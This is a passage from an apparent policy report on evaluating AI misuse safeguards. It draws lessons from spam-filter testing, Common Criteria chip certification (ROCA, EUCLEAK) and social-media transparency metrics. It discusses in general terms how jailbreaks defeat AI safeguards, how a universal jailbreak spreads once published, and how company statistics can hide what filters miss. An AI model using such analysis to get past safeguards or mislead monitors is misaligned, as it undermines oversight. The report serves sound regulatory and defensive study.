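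AI models have made it easy to send every recipient a differently worded message, which weakens filters that look for repeated text. Răileanu and Luca don't estimate how much of the June spam AI wrote. Eight of the eleven products caught more than 99.8% of it, so AI writing has not prevented most products from catching ordinary bulk spam.

Filters had become good at spotting suspicious senders. The messages that Răileanu and Luca single out as difficult relied more on trusted senders than on clever writing. One was a phishing message that arrived as a notification from Jira, a widely used workplace tool, and passed the usual check that the sender was genuine. Another came from a business account that had probably been hijacked.

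### What carries over to AI safeguards

Regulators could require time-ordered tests of AI safeguards without much difficulty. The company would keep a frozen copy of the model and its filters and record the date of the newest training example. Each month, a tester would try the frozen copy on jailbreaks that appeared after that date and on harmless requests from that month. The results would show how fast the safeguard decays when nobody maintains it. Running the same test on the current version would show how much the company's updates help.

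AI filters' scores are probably inflated in the same way as malware detectors' scores, which would help explain why the best filter in Young's comparison did much worse on new prompts than on public ones. A company that reports a high score should therefore have to show that its test prompts are newer than its training data.

A time-ordered test is weaker than an adaptive one. The jailbreaks circulating in a given month may be aimed at other companies' models, so a frozen safeguard could hold up well against them and still fail against someone who studied it for a day. Time-ordered tests are most useful between adaptive tests, when the regulator could respond to a sudden drop in the monthly results by calling the expert testers back early.

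The spam record is also a good argument for renewing safeguards often. Cormack and Lynam's learning filters kept up with spammers for eight months, while the fixed rules fell behind. But a person corrected every mistake these filters made, and AI companies often have no one to do that. Cormack and Lynam also ran a version of SpamAssassin that treated its own judgements as correct. By the end of the eight months, it was missing 2.7% of spam, about twice as much as the version that a person corrected.

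Email users help correct spam filters because they suffer from the mistakes and can report the spam that reaches their inboxes. When an AI model gives someone instructions for a weapon, the person who sees the mistake wanted the instructions and has little reason to report it. Victims of fraud may complain eventually, but they often won't know that the criminal used an AI model, or which one.

Catastrophic misuse is also too rare for a company to notice from real cases that a safeguard is getting worse. If a spam filter's catch rate fell from 95% to 85%, a mailbox like Virus Bulletin's would receive nearly 10,000 extra spam messages in 16 days. Suppose only 20 people a year seriously try to get a particular model to help with a biological weapon. The same fall would let through about two more of them, and the company might never find out about either.

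For these harms, testers have to supply the feedback that users provide for spam. The TREC results suggest that companies should act on it quickly, since delaying feedback by about 1,000 messages roughly tripled the error of a leading filter. That result can't be converted into a deadline for an AI company, but the fix for a jailbreak that a tester reports in March should not have to wait for a new model in September.

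## Security certification and its record

Security certification estimates how much effort an attacker would need to break a product, whereas spam tests count the messages that get past a filter. The main certification system, the Common Criteria, has existed since around 2000 and covers products such as passport chips, payment terminals and operating systems. Researchers have proposed grading AI safeguards too, and the record of certified chips gives some idea of how far to trust such a grade.

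### From security target to certificate

A vendor that wants a certificate first writes a security target, a document stating which parts of the product the evaluation covers, which threats those parts should withstand and what the vendor assumes about the environment where the product will be used. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that the vendor sends the target and supporting evidence to a private testing laboratory. The laboratory checks the evidence against the target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A certification body, often a government agency, then reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate.

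Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2025), certified a family of Infineon security chips in December 2025. TÜV Informationstechnik, a laboratory in Essen, evaluated the chips. They received the highest of the five vulnerability analysis levels in the Common Criteria, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. A product must resist attackers with "basic" attack potential at the first two levels, "enhanced-basic" at the third, "moderate" at the fourth and "high" at the fifth.

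The level means little without the security target. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably didn't test the network connection, where many real attackers would start. A company could do the same with an AI safeguard by assuming, for instance, that users never upload files.

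### Scoring an attack

Attack potential is a score for the effort an attack requires. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the official scoring table for chips in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Evaluators give points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment and access to samples. They score each factor twice, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another chip, and add up the points. For the second score, they assume a different attacker has full written instructions from the first attacker.

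Suppose a specialist wants to clone transit cards. She spends three weeks measuring the chip's electrical behaviour with €50,000 of equipment, ruins 12 cards and works out how to extract the secret key. A technician with her instructions and similar equipment can then clone another card in an afternoon.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating the attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
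| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 3 | One afternoon | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Access | 12 cards | 1 | 1 card | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 12 | | 9 |

The total is 21. A score of 16 to 20 means that the chip resists attackers with basic attack potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 moderate, and 31 or more high. If this is the easiest attack on the card, the card can pass at the third level but not the fourth.

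Secrecy can raise the score. If the specialist had needed documents that only a few teams at the manufacturer can see, that would have added four points and put the card in the moderate band. If those documents leaked, the score would lose the four points. The score also depends on how many cards one successful attack exposes. If all the cards share a master key and the specialist extracts it, repeating the attack adds no points, and the total drops to 12, which is too low for any rating.

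The points depend on a lot of judgement, even though they look precise. Evaluators often estimate how much effort it would take to repeat an attack instead of repeating it. The developer can challenge the evaluators' figures, and if the two can't agree, the certification body decides. In the transit card example, one point separates a pass at the third level from a fail.

A score can also fall while the chip stays the same. When someone invents a new type of attack, evaluators at first count the time and expertise that went into developing it. Certification bodies later set a date after which that work no longer counts, because other attackers can build on it.

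### What the European scheme adds

Since February 2025 the EU has had its own version of the Common Criteria, called EUCC, which replaces national schemes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) bars vendors from certifying themselves, normally limits certificates to five years, and requires each country's authority to check at least 4% of them every year. At that minimum, random selection would give a five-year certificate about an 18% chance of being checked before it expires. Authorities choose according to risk, so the chance should be higher for products they consider riskier.

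A vendor that learns of a possible flaw must record it and analyse its impact, scoring the attack where that applies. If the flaw probably affects the certificate, the vendor must report it and propose a fix. The certification body must withdraw the certificate if the vendor can't fix a flaw that attackers at the certified level could exploit.

The scheme is less strict when attacks improve but the product stays the same. A vendor can ask for a new assessment against current attacks, and the certification body can start a review itself, but neither has a regular date. A certificate could therefore stay valid for five years on the basis of its original attack tests. If there is a reassessment, the laboratory that did the original evaluation carries it out and reuses any results that still apply.

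The rules on product changes are tighter. Everything a vendor sells under a certificate must be "strictly identical" to the product the laboratory evaluated. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) classes a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as a major change, which requires a new evaluation. To avoid delaying urgent fixes, EUCC lets vendors have their patching procedure certified in advance. They can then release a critical patch while the laboratory is still evaluating it, if they submit it within five working days. The 2025 amendment also requires ENISA to publish the security target for every certificate, so buyers can check for assumptions like the camera's.

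### Two flaws in certified chips

Both of the best-known failures of certified chips involve Infineon's cryptographic software. The first, ROCA, affected RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and the key is secure only if nobody can work out those primes. Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, which made them much easier to find.

An attacker needed the public key and some computing power, but not the chip. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) estimated in *ROCA* that an attack would cost $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. They found the flaw in January 2017 by studying the statistical properties of keys from smartcards, without taking a chip apart. It had been in certified devices since at least 2012, about five years earlier. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true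 number could be hundreds of times higher.

Janovsky and colleagues linked the ROCA flaw directly to 16 certificates and found another 119 that refer to those 16. Some of the products certified in those 119 may not have the flaw, because one certificate can mention another for unrelated reasons.

These links between certificates caused problems in Estonia. A memo sent to all EU members in June 2017 named two affected certificates, but Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same software library. The government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with those cards.

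The second flaw, EUCLEAK, became public in September 2024. Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab discovered that one step of Infineon's digital signature calculation took slightly different amounts of time depending on secret numbers. An attacker who holds a probe near the chip for a few minutes can record its electromagnetic emissions and later work out the key. The attacker can then clone a YubiKey 5, a popular device for secure logins, if it has older firmware. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

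BSI later issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with corrected software. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the agency was still analysing other products that used Infineon's chips and software.

### Did the grade fail?

Defenders of certification can argue that these cases don't discredit it, because a certificate means only that breaking a product takes a stated level of effort, not that the product is unbreakable. EUCLEAK requires physical access, skill and equipment that costs about $11,000, according to SC Media. NinjaLab itself advises that using an affected YubiKey is still safer than not using one. This advice is sensible because most people are much more likely to face phishing than an attack with an electromagnetic probe.

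But the top level of certification is supposed to cover attackers with probes. Equipment worth $11,000 is near the bottom of ENISA's "specialised" category, which earns seven of the 31 points a chip needs. ENISA also lists timing and electromagnetic attacks among the methods evaluators must consider. Heise online reports that the affected chips met the security criteria only with updated software, so the flaw seems to have been within the grade's scope.

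The same is probably true of ROCA. On a generous scoring, discovering the flaw would earn 16 points, for more than four months of work by several kinds of expert with specialised computing equipment. Repeating the attack on a 2,048-bit key might earn 12, for up to a month of rented computing by a proficient attacker. The total of 28 is below the 31 required for the top level, which security chips usually aim for. An official score might differ, since evaluators have to consult the certification body about cryptography. Still, both flaws look like attacks that the evaluations should have found.

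A certificate is partly a report that skilled attackers failed, so it has the weaknesses of any such report. ENISA advises that testing a new chip from scratch should take about three person-months. Roche could spend longer on one idea than a laboratory could, because a laboratory has a deadline and other attacks to try.

The 80 evaluations that missed EUCLEAK are also weaker evidence than they sound. If each had independently had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be under 2%, so either the chance was much smaller or the evaluations weren't independent. At least some of them plausibly weren't, because a laboratory evaluating a card built on a certified chip relies on the earlier evaluation of the chip and is not supposed to repeat it, so a mistake in that evaluation can pass into many later certificates.

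### The wider record

Two famous flaws are too few to estimate how often certification fails. Janovsky and colleagues compared 5,356 current and expired certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities and linked 362 of the certificates, about 7%, to at least one vulnerability.

The true share of certified products with a known vulnerability is probably higher. The researchers could match only 684 certificates to a product listed in the database, and more than half of those had a known vulnerability. But that figure is probably too high for certified products as a whole, because products often enter the database when someone reports a flaw in them. The chip industry rarely reports flaws there, so the researchers left smartcards out of most of their analysis.

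For the remaining products, they tested whether higher levels went with fewer or milder flaws. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that flaws always became fewer or milder as the level rose. The vulnerability analysis level had a correlation of −0.08 with the number of flaws and −0.34 with their average severity. Higher-level products therefore had almost as many known flaws, but somewhat less serious ones. This is modest evidence in favour of certification, though part of the link could come from differences in the kinds of product submitted for high levels.

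Vendors did not always deal with known flaws promptly. About 41% of the vulnerabilities linked to certified products were public before the certification date, although some of those products may already have contained a fix. Three years after its product was certified, one vendor issued an update to fix three flaws that had been public before certification. Other vendors argued that a flaw was outside the certified part of the product, and gave their reasons in reports that the public can't read.

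### Who pays the laboratory

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, criticized the Common Criteria for letting vendors choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, because vendors can look for the laboratory that will give them the least trouble. Janovsky and colleagues agree that this gives laboratories a reason to pass products that should fail. An evaluation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is enough to make this incentive matter. The EU's Digital Services Act creates a similar conflict of interest by letting platforms choose their own auditors.

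The usual reply is that the laboratories are checked too. Under EUCC, a laboratory needs authorisation from a national authority before it can evaluate products at the three highest levels. The authority interviews the laboratory's staff and reviews at least one pilot evaluation. The certification bodies that issue these certificates undergo a peer assessment at least every five years, carried out by experts from certification bodies in at least two other countries. A laboratory that passes bad products could lose its authorisation, which would harm its business far more than displeasing one client.

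These checks probably deter obvious leniency. They are less likely to reveal a laboratory that follows every procedure but doesn't look very hard. The peer assessors need to examine only two high-level product evaluations, and their own organisations will face the same kind of assessment later. Assessors also can't easily notice a flaw that nobody has thought of, so better incentives alone might not have exposed EUCLEAK.

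Outsiders could catch more mistakes if they could repeat the tests, but laboratories usually keep their methods and results confidential. Janovsky and colleagues recommend automating and publishing some of the tests. That would work for routine checks but not for attacks on AI safeguards, which have to stay confidential.

### Proposals for grading AI safeguards

AI safeguards have no equivalent of the Common Criteria. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that this is partly why US officials "improvised" when they began to doubt the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the episode that led to the export controls of June 2026.

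The most detailed recent proposal is *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Most of its seven recommendations have a rough counterpart in chip certification.

| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest counterpart for chips |
|---|---|
| Report results on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk, with false positive rates | Standard functional tests |
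| Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do | Attack potential |
| Judge the safeguards for each major way of offering the model, not once per model | The security target |
| State how requirements rise as the model gives more help with biology | The five vulnerability analysis levels |
| Report how the company reassesses its safeguards after new findings | Vulnerability handling |
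| Give vetted researchers special access | None |
| Add other oversight wherever this access loosens the model's restrictions | None |

The last two rows have no counterpart because a bank card doesn't need to give any customer its secret key, whereas an AI model does need to answer a vaccine researcher's questions.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one candidate for a shared benchmark, which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and still answer safe ones. But it is a fixed test, so GovAI's second recommendation is at least as important as the first.

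GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine results for the model, access controls and monitoring after release. A level would indicate whether the safeguards together are adequate against a particular kind of attacker. This is better than grading the model alone, but GovAI calls the framework preliminary, and a composite can hide a serious weakness. For example, excellent monitoring might offset weak refusals in the final grade, even though it can't take back weapon instructions that someone has already received.

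Companies can already buy certificates for AI, but these mostly don't measure whether safeguards withstand attackers who adapt. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Its certificates normally last three years, with an audit every year. An auditor might confirm that a company has a process for testing its safeguards, but the certificate doesn't show how hard they are to break. AIUC-1, a newer private standard for AI agents, comes closer to measuring this because it requires companies to repeat attack tests at least every quarter.

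### An attack that anyone can copy

The most useful idea to borrow from chip certification is its separate score for how hard an attack is to repeat. Even after Roche published EUCLEAK, each new attacker needed the victim's device, the equipment and considerable skill. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how specialists at the security company NCC Group set out to reproduce it in late 2024. ROCA was easier to repeat because it worked remotely, but breaking each 2,048-bit key still cost thousands of dollars. By contrast, a jailbreak can be a piece of text that anyone can copy for free.

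Suppose a team with several kinds of expertise spends seven months finding a universal jailbreak and then posts it online. ENISA's table gives 14 points for finding it: six for time, seven for expertise and one for ordinary computers. Repeating it takes a minute and no skill, so that adds only the two points for a computer. The total of 16 barely reaches the basic band.

The general Common Criteria method, which evaluators use for most other products, would give a very different answer because it does not separate finding an attack from repeating it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry group for secure devices, lists the method's maximum scores as 19 for time, given to attacks that take more than six months, and 8 for expertise. The same jailbreak would therefore score at least 27, and the top band starts at 25. Regulators shouldn't let companies choose between these methods. They should probably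 ask for separate scores for finding and repeating an attack, because a single total can hide that the second attacker needs almost no effort. FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak has a similar limit, since it mainly measures the cost of finding one.

GlobalPlatform's experts face a milder version of this problem with connected devices. They consider remote attacks far more important than physical ones and call the scaling of attacks "catastrophic".

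A fast response can make an attack less useful. ENISA gives the example of a stolen card that the issuer deactivates within days. If extracting the card's key takes a week, the attack counts as "not practical", which is enough for the highest rating. An AI company could earn similar credit for blocking a jailbreak within hours, but only against misuse that takes time or repetition, such as large-scale fraud.

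Access controls could also make copying harder. If a jailbreak works only from a verified account, and the company closes the account soon after someone uses the jailbreak, the attacker needs another account for each further use. A grade could include the number of accounts needed, much as ENISA's table includes the number of cards. The grade would then have to apply to one particular way of offering the model, as GovAI recommends, because the same text might work without these restrictions on another company's platform.

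The requirement that certified products stay identical is harder to apply to AI. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that changing a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can change its test results without a new release. A certificate would have to list such settings and the version of every filter. It would also go out of date quickly. A Common Criteria evaluation can take months or years, and Anthropic has retrained Fable 5's classifiers more often than that.

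Certifying the patching procedure in advance, as EUCC allows, would help with urgent fixes. But before a laboratory approves such a procedure for a chip, it verifies that patches to one part can't affect the security of the rest. Nobody can offer the same assurance about a retrained classifier, because new training examples can change how it responds to prompts unrelated to the fix, so the laboratory would have to retest the whole system after each retraining.

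## Company statistics: content moderation transparency reports

Much of what regulators know about safeguards in use comes from companies' own statistics, because a company can watch its safeguard every day, while a laboratory may examine it for a few months. Social networks have published these statistics for years, and AI developers now publish similar figures. Most of the figures describe what the company caught, but a regulator also needs to know what it missed.

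### What platforms must publish

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or restricts an account must send a short "statement of reasons" to a public database run by the European Commission. Platforms must also publish transparency reports with overall totals once a year, or every six months for the largest platforms.

Platforms used to choose their own formats for these reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced those formats with standard templates. The largest platforms first used the templates for reports covering the second half of 2025, which they published by the end of February 2026.

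Platforms must report how many restrictions they imposed, for what kind of violation, and how many followed automated detection alone. They must also give error rates for their automated tools in each official EU language, and the number of user complaints that led them to reverse a decision. The written part of the template also requires "a measure of exposure", such as the percentage of views that went to illegal or prohibited content. This is probably the most useful figure for judging a safeguard.

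### Why removal counts are ambiguous

TikTok removed about 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), and about 112 million in the second half. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the second total included comments for the first time, so at least part of the fourfold rise came from a change in counting. Social Media Today attributed the rise to more users and better detection, but TikTok's EU audience grew by only about 5%.

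A removal count can also fall for reasons that have little to do with abuse. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* explains that TikTok removed fewer comments late in 2025 because it had begun making some comments less visible instead of removing them.

Even if a platform's rules and counting methods stay the same, a regulator can't interpret a removal count without knowing how much prohibited material exists. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 scam posts one year and 20,000 the next. If there were 100,000 scam posts in both years, the share it caught doubled from 10% to 20%. If the number of scam posts rose from 100,000 to 400,000, the share fell from 10% to 5%.

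The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) welcomes how easily people can now compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. But Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that Pinterest submitted about two statements of reasons for each monthly EU user, while LinkedIn submitted one for every 300. This gap doesn't show which company has better safeguards, because people use the sites for very different things and the companies count differently.

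### Found before any report

Many platforms publish a "proactive rate", the share of removed items that the platform found before any user reported them. Suppose a platform has 20,000 prohibited items and removes 1,000 of them, 950 of which it found before any report. Its proactive rate is 95%, but 19,000 prohibited items are still there. Unless the removed items were much more widely viewed than the rest, nearly all the harm remains.

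A platform can even raise its proactive rate by ignoring user reports. Suppose users in this example correctly report 500 items that the automated system missed. If the platform removes all 500, its proactive rate is 66% (950 out of 1,450). If it removes only 50, the rate is 95%, but 450 more prohibited items stay online.

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the resulting articles. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Meta responded that the documents gave "a selective view" of its work against scams.

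Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. A December 2024 document that Horwitz obtained estimated that Meta's users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. These numbers are compatible because the first counts ads and the second counts views, and a single ad can have millions of views. The second number is much closer to what a regulator needs, but Meta had not published it.

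Facebook itself has warned against relying on the proactive rate. Its rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Guy Rosen, then a Facebook vice president, acknowledged in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that this does not show how much the company misses. He argued that the amount of hate speech people see is a better measure.

### The Christchurch video

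Opponents who alter their material make the missing items harder to count. In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook took it down. According to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), Facebook then created a digital fingerprint of the video, which let its systems recognise and remove visually similar copies automatically.

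In the first 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked 1.2 million (80%) at upload and removed the other 300,000 after they had appeared. Rosen, in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, attributes the failure to block these 300,000 to the number of different versions. One group kept uploading copies edited to defeat the matching system, and many other people changed the video unintentionally, for instance by filming a television screen. Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack as well as the picture.

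The 80% is a share of the copies that Facebook found. In its two statements, Facebook did not estimate how many copies it had missed, or how many people had watched the 300,000 that got through. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that altered copies were still on Facebook a year later. The total left out any copy that the system failed to recognise, so successful edits made Facebook's figures look better.

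### Accuracy, precision and recall

The EU templates require three measures of how well automated tools work. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone. Precision is the share of removed items that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the tool caught. Trujillo and colleagues collected the values that platforms reported for the second half of 2025.

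| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook could report 100% accuracy while missing nearly half of the prohibited material because most posts are harmless. Suppose a million posts include 1,000 that break the rules. A tool with Facebook's precision and recall catches 520 of these, misses 480 and wrongly removes about 22 harmless posts. It makes about 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%. A tool that removed nothing would make 1,000 mistakes and be 99.9% accurate.

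Regulators need recall most, but a company can calculate it only if it knows roughly how much it missed. If it counts only the missed items that users reported, its recall will look too high. The template adds to the confusion by requiring precision and recall "for automatically removed content", which, taken literally, would exclude everything the tool missed. YouTube's 0.15% is so low that it probably reflects an unusual definition rather than a tool that catches almost nothing, especially as YouTube reported 99.96% for ads. A regulator can't safely conclude from these figures that X's tools are better than Facebook's.

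Companies can also make wrongful removals look rare by dividing them by a larger total. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, and also that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. Both figures describe the same errors, but the first is a share of all content, which is close to a false positive rate, while the second is the share of removed posts that should have stayed up.

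Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers check a random sample of removed items to estimate this error rate. The sample is better evidence than appeals, since many people never appeal and those who do may have unusually strong cases. Appeals against removals also don't measure what a filter missed. The EU template partly fixes this by requiring platforms to count complaints from people whose reports they rejected.

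### Measuring what people see

Prevalence is the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content. It counts views rather than items because a post that goes viral can do much more harm than one that nobody sees. To estimate it, a company draws a random sample of views and has reviewers check what each user saw.

Suppose reviewers check 50,000 views and find 25 that break the rules. The estimated prevalence is 0.05%, the level Rosen reported for hate speech in 2021. Chance could easily have produced a few more or fewer violations, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.03% to 0.07%. A small sample can't reliably detect even large changes. If prevalence fell by half, from 0.10% to 0.05%, the number of violations in a sample of 10,000 views would typically fall from ten to five, and a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

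Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives much narrower ranges. It estimates that adult nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. A simple random sample would need more than a million views to produce a range that narrow.

Companies can reduce the work by sampling risky content more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that does this and corrects for the oversampling. A view that is ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. The estimate remains unbiased, but well-disguised material looks safe and is rarely sampled, so the estimate is least certain for the content opponents have worked hardest to hide.

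A larger problem is that reviewers may not recognise violations. If another 25 of the 50,000 views contained scams that reviewers mistook for ordinary shops, the true prevalence would be 0.10%. This is well outside the reported range, because the margin of error covers only random variation in the sample. As some indication of how much people can miss, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that new AI systems caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did.

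Better reviewing can make a platform look worse. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. A regulator could require companies to relabel part of the previous sample whenever they change their rules or methods, to separate such effects from real changes.

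Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. This could catch more disguised material and make larger samples affordable. But if the AI that labels the sample is similar to the AI that removes posts, an opponent who fools one may fool both, and measured prevalence could fall while the harm grows. Regulators should have their own reviewers check some of the sampled views, including some that the company's AI labelled harmless.

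Prevalence also depends on what the rules prohibit. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules, according to the Reuters articles reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes. Reviewers applying the same rules to a random sample would have counted scams like the other 77% as acceptable.

Despite these problems, prevalence is much better than a removal count for judging whether a safeguard reduces harm, but it doesn't isolate the safeguard's effect. Meta reported that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% of views between late 2025 and mid-2026 because of world events. A filter that caught the same share of violent posts as before would have let more of them through.

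### When the official records disagree

The EU has two records of the same activity, so outsiders can check one against the other. Trujillo and colleagues checked 630 million statements of reasons from eight social networks against the first standardised transparency reports. For each platform, they compared the two records' counts of actions it took on its own initiative against content that broke its terms.

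| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The two columns should be about the same. X's case is the strangest, because its transparency report was among the best of the eight but its database entries were the worst. In the few entries it submitted, X claimed that people working without automation had dealt with nearly every item on the day it appeared. The researchers call this implausible and suspect that separate teams at X prepare the two records.

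These discrepancies don't prove that any company lied, but they make it risky to rely on either record alone. Even if the two records agreed, that would be only modest evidence of accuracy, since a company could copy the same wrong number into both. The study also tests the quality of the reporting, not of the moderation, and a platform could keep perfect records of a filter that misses most scams.

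Trujillo and colleagues recommend checking reports automatically before publication and defining terms such as "automated" more precisely. Both changes would help, and the first would take little work, but a regulator still couldn't tell from the reports how much prohibited material the platforms missed.

### What AI developers report

AI developers' reports on misuse mostly describe individual cases. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to try to extort money from at least 17 organisations. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers influence operations from countries including Russia, Iran and France, and shares technical signs that other defenders can use to recognise them.

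These reports are valuable because they show how people misuse AI, which designers of attack tests can only guess. They also show that the company can detect some misuse. But a count of 40 networks could include nearly all the active ones or only a small fraction, and the count could rise because the company hired more investigators.

A proactive rate would be even less useful for an AI model than for a social network. Outsiders rarely report misuse of a model, so almost every case the company finds will count as "proactive", however few it finds.

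Counts of banned accounts are also hard to interpret because one person can have several accounts, a problem eSafety raised about Australia's account removals. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, but a scam centre can open new ones. Banning the same fraudster 50 times raises a company's total without showing that its safeguards work.

| What a company can easily report | What is missing | What a regulator could require |
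|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | The number of people behind them | An estimate of how many had been banned before |
| Cases of misuse disrupted | Cases the company missed | Prevalence in a random sample of conversations |
| Cases found by its own systems | Cases that outsiders found first | The source of each case |
| The date of each ban | What the user obtained before it | Time and successful harmful requests before the ban |
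| Successful appeals | Mistakes that nobody appealed | The error rate in a random sample of bans |

For common kinds of misuse, a developer could estimate prevalence much as a social network does. Suppose it samples 100,000 of the 50 million conversations in a month and finds 20 that helped with fraud. That implies about 10,000 such conversations, with a 95% range of roughly 6,000 to 15,000. If 1,000 of them came from accounts it banned for fraud, it caught about a tenth. Reviewers would have to read private conversations, so the company should remove names first and show reviewers as few conversations as possible.

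This method fails for very rare misuse. Even a sample of a million conversations will probably contain no serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon, so a clean sample would be almost worthless as evidence.

For misuse that is neither very common nor very rare, a regulator could roughly estimate the total by comparing two ways of finding it. Suppose automated monitoring finds 300 fraudsters, and tips from banks and police identify 100, including 30 that monitoring also found. Monitoring caught 30% of the fraudsters that outsiders knew about. If it caught 30% of all fraudsters, there were about 1,000. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. Careful criminals probably evade both methods, which would make the estimate too low, but it is still more informative than announcing 370 bans.

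### What to keep secret

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Scammers can switch languages if they learn that a platform's filter works badly in one of them, or finish sooner if they learn that the platform usually takes nine days to close a fraudulent account. The Reuters documents show that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Scammers who knew that threshold could have tried to stay below it.

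The objection is strongest for detailed figures about a weakness that still exists, and much weaker for totals. Knowing that scams account for 0.3% of all views doesn't help anyone write a scam, and persistent attackers already learn a lot from seeing which of their attempts succeed. Companies also have a commercial reason for secrecy, since an embarrassing figure can lead to fines or lost customers.

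Confidential reporting can address most of the legitimate concerns. A company could publish its overall prevalence, error rate and definitions, and give the regulator the breakdown by language, the detection thresholds and the sampled material. It could publish more detail after fixing a weakness. FAR.AI already handles successful jailbreaks in a similar way.

For *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), Facebook gave outside advisers confidential details of how it sampled, labelled and measured violations, and the advisers published their conclusions. The arrangement shows that outsiders can examine these methods without publishing a guide for attackers. Facebook took part voluntarily, but a regulator could make such access compulsory.

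An accountant's approval does not replace that access. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an auditor's opinion that Meta's moderation figures for late 2021 were "fairly stated" according to specified criteria. The opinion is useful evidence that Meta followed its own definitions, but a company could pass the same check with a proactive rate of 95% while 19,000 of 20,000 prohibited items stayed online.

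Confidential reporting requires the public to trust the regulator, which may lack the staff to analyse the data or be reluctant to criticise a company it works with. The regulator should therefore publish its own estimate of how much each company misses, with a margin of error, even if it can't publish the evidence. To challenge the estimate, a company would have to give the regulator better data.

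## Checks from outside: user surveys and covert tests

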